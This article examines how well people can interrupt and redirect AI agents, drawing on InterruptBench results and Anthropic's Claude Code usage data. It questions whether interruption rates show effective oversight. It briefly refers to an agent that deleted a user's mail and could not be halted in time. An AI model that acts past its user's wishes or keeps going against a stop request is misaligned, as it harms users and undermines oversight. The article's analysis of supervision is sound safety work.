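Sometimes the person wants the agent to continue, but with a different goal. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests this with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop's administration pages, a map and an online shop. The agent's clicks and typing change the state of these sites, and the changes remain after an interruption.

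There are three kinds of interruption. An addition supplies a missing detail, such as the starting point of a route. A revision corrects a mistake, such as the wrong month for a sales report. A retraction removes a condition, such as a price limit that the user no longer cares about. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an altered request and a message that restored the original meaning. The researchers reviewed all of them.

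They first ran each agent on the altered request and counted its actions. They then replayed that run up to 60% of its length, inserted the message, and let the agent continue from there without resetting anything. To measure how quickly it adapted, they calculated the share of tasks completed within k actions of the interruption:

SR(k) = (number of tasks with τᵢ ≤ k) / N

Here τᵢ is the number of actions the agent took between the interruption and success on task i, and N is the number of tasks. For all six models, this share rose quickly over about the first ten actions and then levelled off.

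The table gives the final success rates, calculated from the paper's counts. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message but had to meet the corrected request anyway.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
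| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The messages clearly helped, most of all when they corrected a mistake. Messages that withdrew a condition helped less, because an agent that meets an unnecessary condition has often done what the user really wanted too.

The researchers conclude that handling interruptions remains difficult even for strong models. That may be true, but their main comparison can't show it because it includes no runs in which the agent had the correct request from the start. Opus failed on almost half the tasks after an addition, but it might have failed on many of those without the interruption. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

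Claude Opus 4.5 did better when the message came later, completing 57.0% of tasks when it arrived 80% of the way through and 47.3% when it arrived 20% of the way through. By contrast, when researchers corrected models in the middle of their reasoning, late updates did more damage. The paper reports that smaller models got worse with later messages, but some of that data looks miscopied. Three of the four rows for interrupted Haiku runs are identical to DeepSeek's, including the scores for individual sites, and one of Mistral's is identical to Qwen's.

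Another test split the information needed for each task across three messages. As expected, Opus's success rate rose from 5.5% with no messages to 41.8% with all three. DeepSeek's fell from 21.2% after the second message to 20.6% after the third. The researchers interpret this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

Adapting to an addition changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but it made the models write more. Haiku's output grew by 44% and Opus's by 8%. For most models, the largest increases in actions and output came in tasks that failed with or without the message, or that failed only with it. After a retraction, all six models took fewer actions than in the uninterrupted runs. But the agents in the uninterrupted runs were still trying to satisfy the condition that the user no longer wanted,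 so the drop isn't evidence that the models adapted efficiently.

The main failure was continuing from an outdated assumption. In the paper's example, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It has already entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point when the user asks it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old address in the "From" field and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the field and recalculates. Unlike a model answering a question, an agent working on a website has to correct the site as well as its own plan.

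InterruptBench tests agents with interruptions designed to add information without invalidating earlier progress. None of them is an order to stop, so the results don't show how often an agent would obey a message like Yue's.

### How long Claude Code runs, and who stops it

Data on real use comes mainly from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026). It reports on "turns" in Claude Code, which correspond to episodes. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts it.

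The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The growth was in a very small share of turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. By the time Anthropic published, it had fallen somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the fall was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

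Longer runs also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors were independent, only about 36% of such runs (0.95²⁰) would be error-free.

Experienced users used full auto-approval more often, and also interrupted the agent more often. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval, where no action needs manual approval. This rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

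Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
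|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | Claude had helped enough for them to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
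| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

When Claude offers a choice between approaches, it has done some analysis and leaves the decision to the user. The agent waits at the boundary between these two stages, which is hard to find in the model's text or activations. But it waits there only when the model produces a question, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. After compaction, Yue's agent failed to ask a question when it needed to.

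These figures predate auto mode, so the sessions with full auto-approval didn't have its automated reviewer. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Newer interruption rates don't seem to be public.

### Reading the interruption rate

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, but the same numbers could have less reassuring explanations.

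Suppose something goes wrong in 10% of turns and new users interrupt half of those, an interruption rate of 5%. Experienced users would reach 9% if they interrupted 90% of such turns, or if they still interrupted half but something went wrong in 18% of their turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

Some interruptions may also replace refusals. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the permission prompt, but a user with auto-approval has to interrupt the agent. Someone who turned on auto-approval would therefore interrupt more often even if they objected to the same actions as before.

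The experienced users may also have supervised agents differently from the start, since they were unusually heavy users. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The published comparison is between levels of experience, and following the same people over time would show whether experience changes behaviour.

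Anthropic's list of reasons doesn't show how many interruptions were meant to prevent harm. A correction could involve anything from a wrong file name to a deletion in progress, and the five reasons in the table cover only 68% of interruptions.

More importantly, none of these figures measures whether the interruption came before the harmful step. Stopping an agent just after it deletes a folder counts the same as stopping it just before. If Yue had been using Claude Code and had pressed the right key at 6:03, that would have counted as an interruption too, even though some of her mail was already in the trash.

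A late interruption matters less if the action can be undone. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements from limited context, and about half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The low average also doesn't help someone whose agent makes an irreversible call.

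In the same sample, Claude detected signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper estimates, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People therefore seem to be less involved in tasks where an agent has more chances to go wrong.

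Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action and should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene. The evidence on permission prompts partly supports the case against requiring approval of every action. Yue's case shows that monitoring an agent doesn't guarantee being able to stop it. She was watching and understood the problem within about a minute, but still couldn't stop the agent from her phone. To be able to intervene, users need a halt that works and that they know how to trigger, preferably after trying it on something unimportant.

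Anthropic could probably measure how well this kind of supervision works, since it can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It has already graded sessions for serious harm in its comparison of manual approval and auto mode. For each harmful session, it could record whether the user interrupted before the damage, during it, afterwards or not at all. Counting the harm that interruptions prevented would be harder, because someone would have to judge what the agent was about to do.
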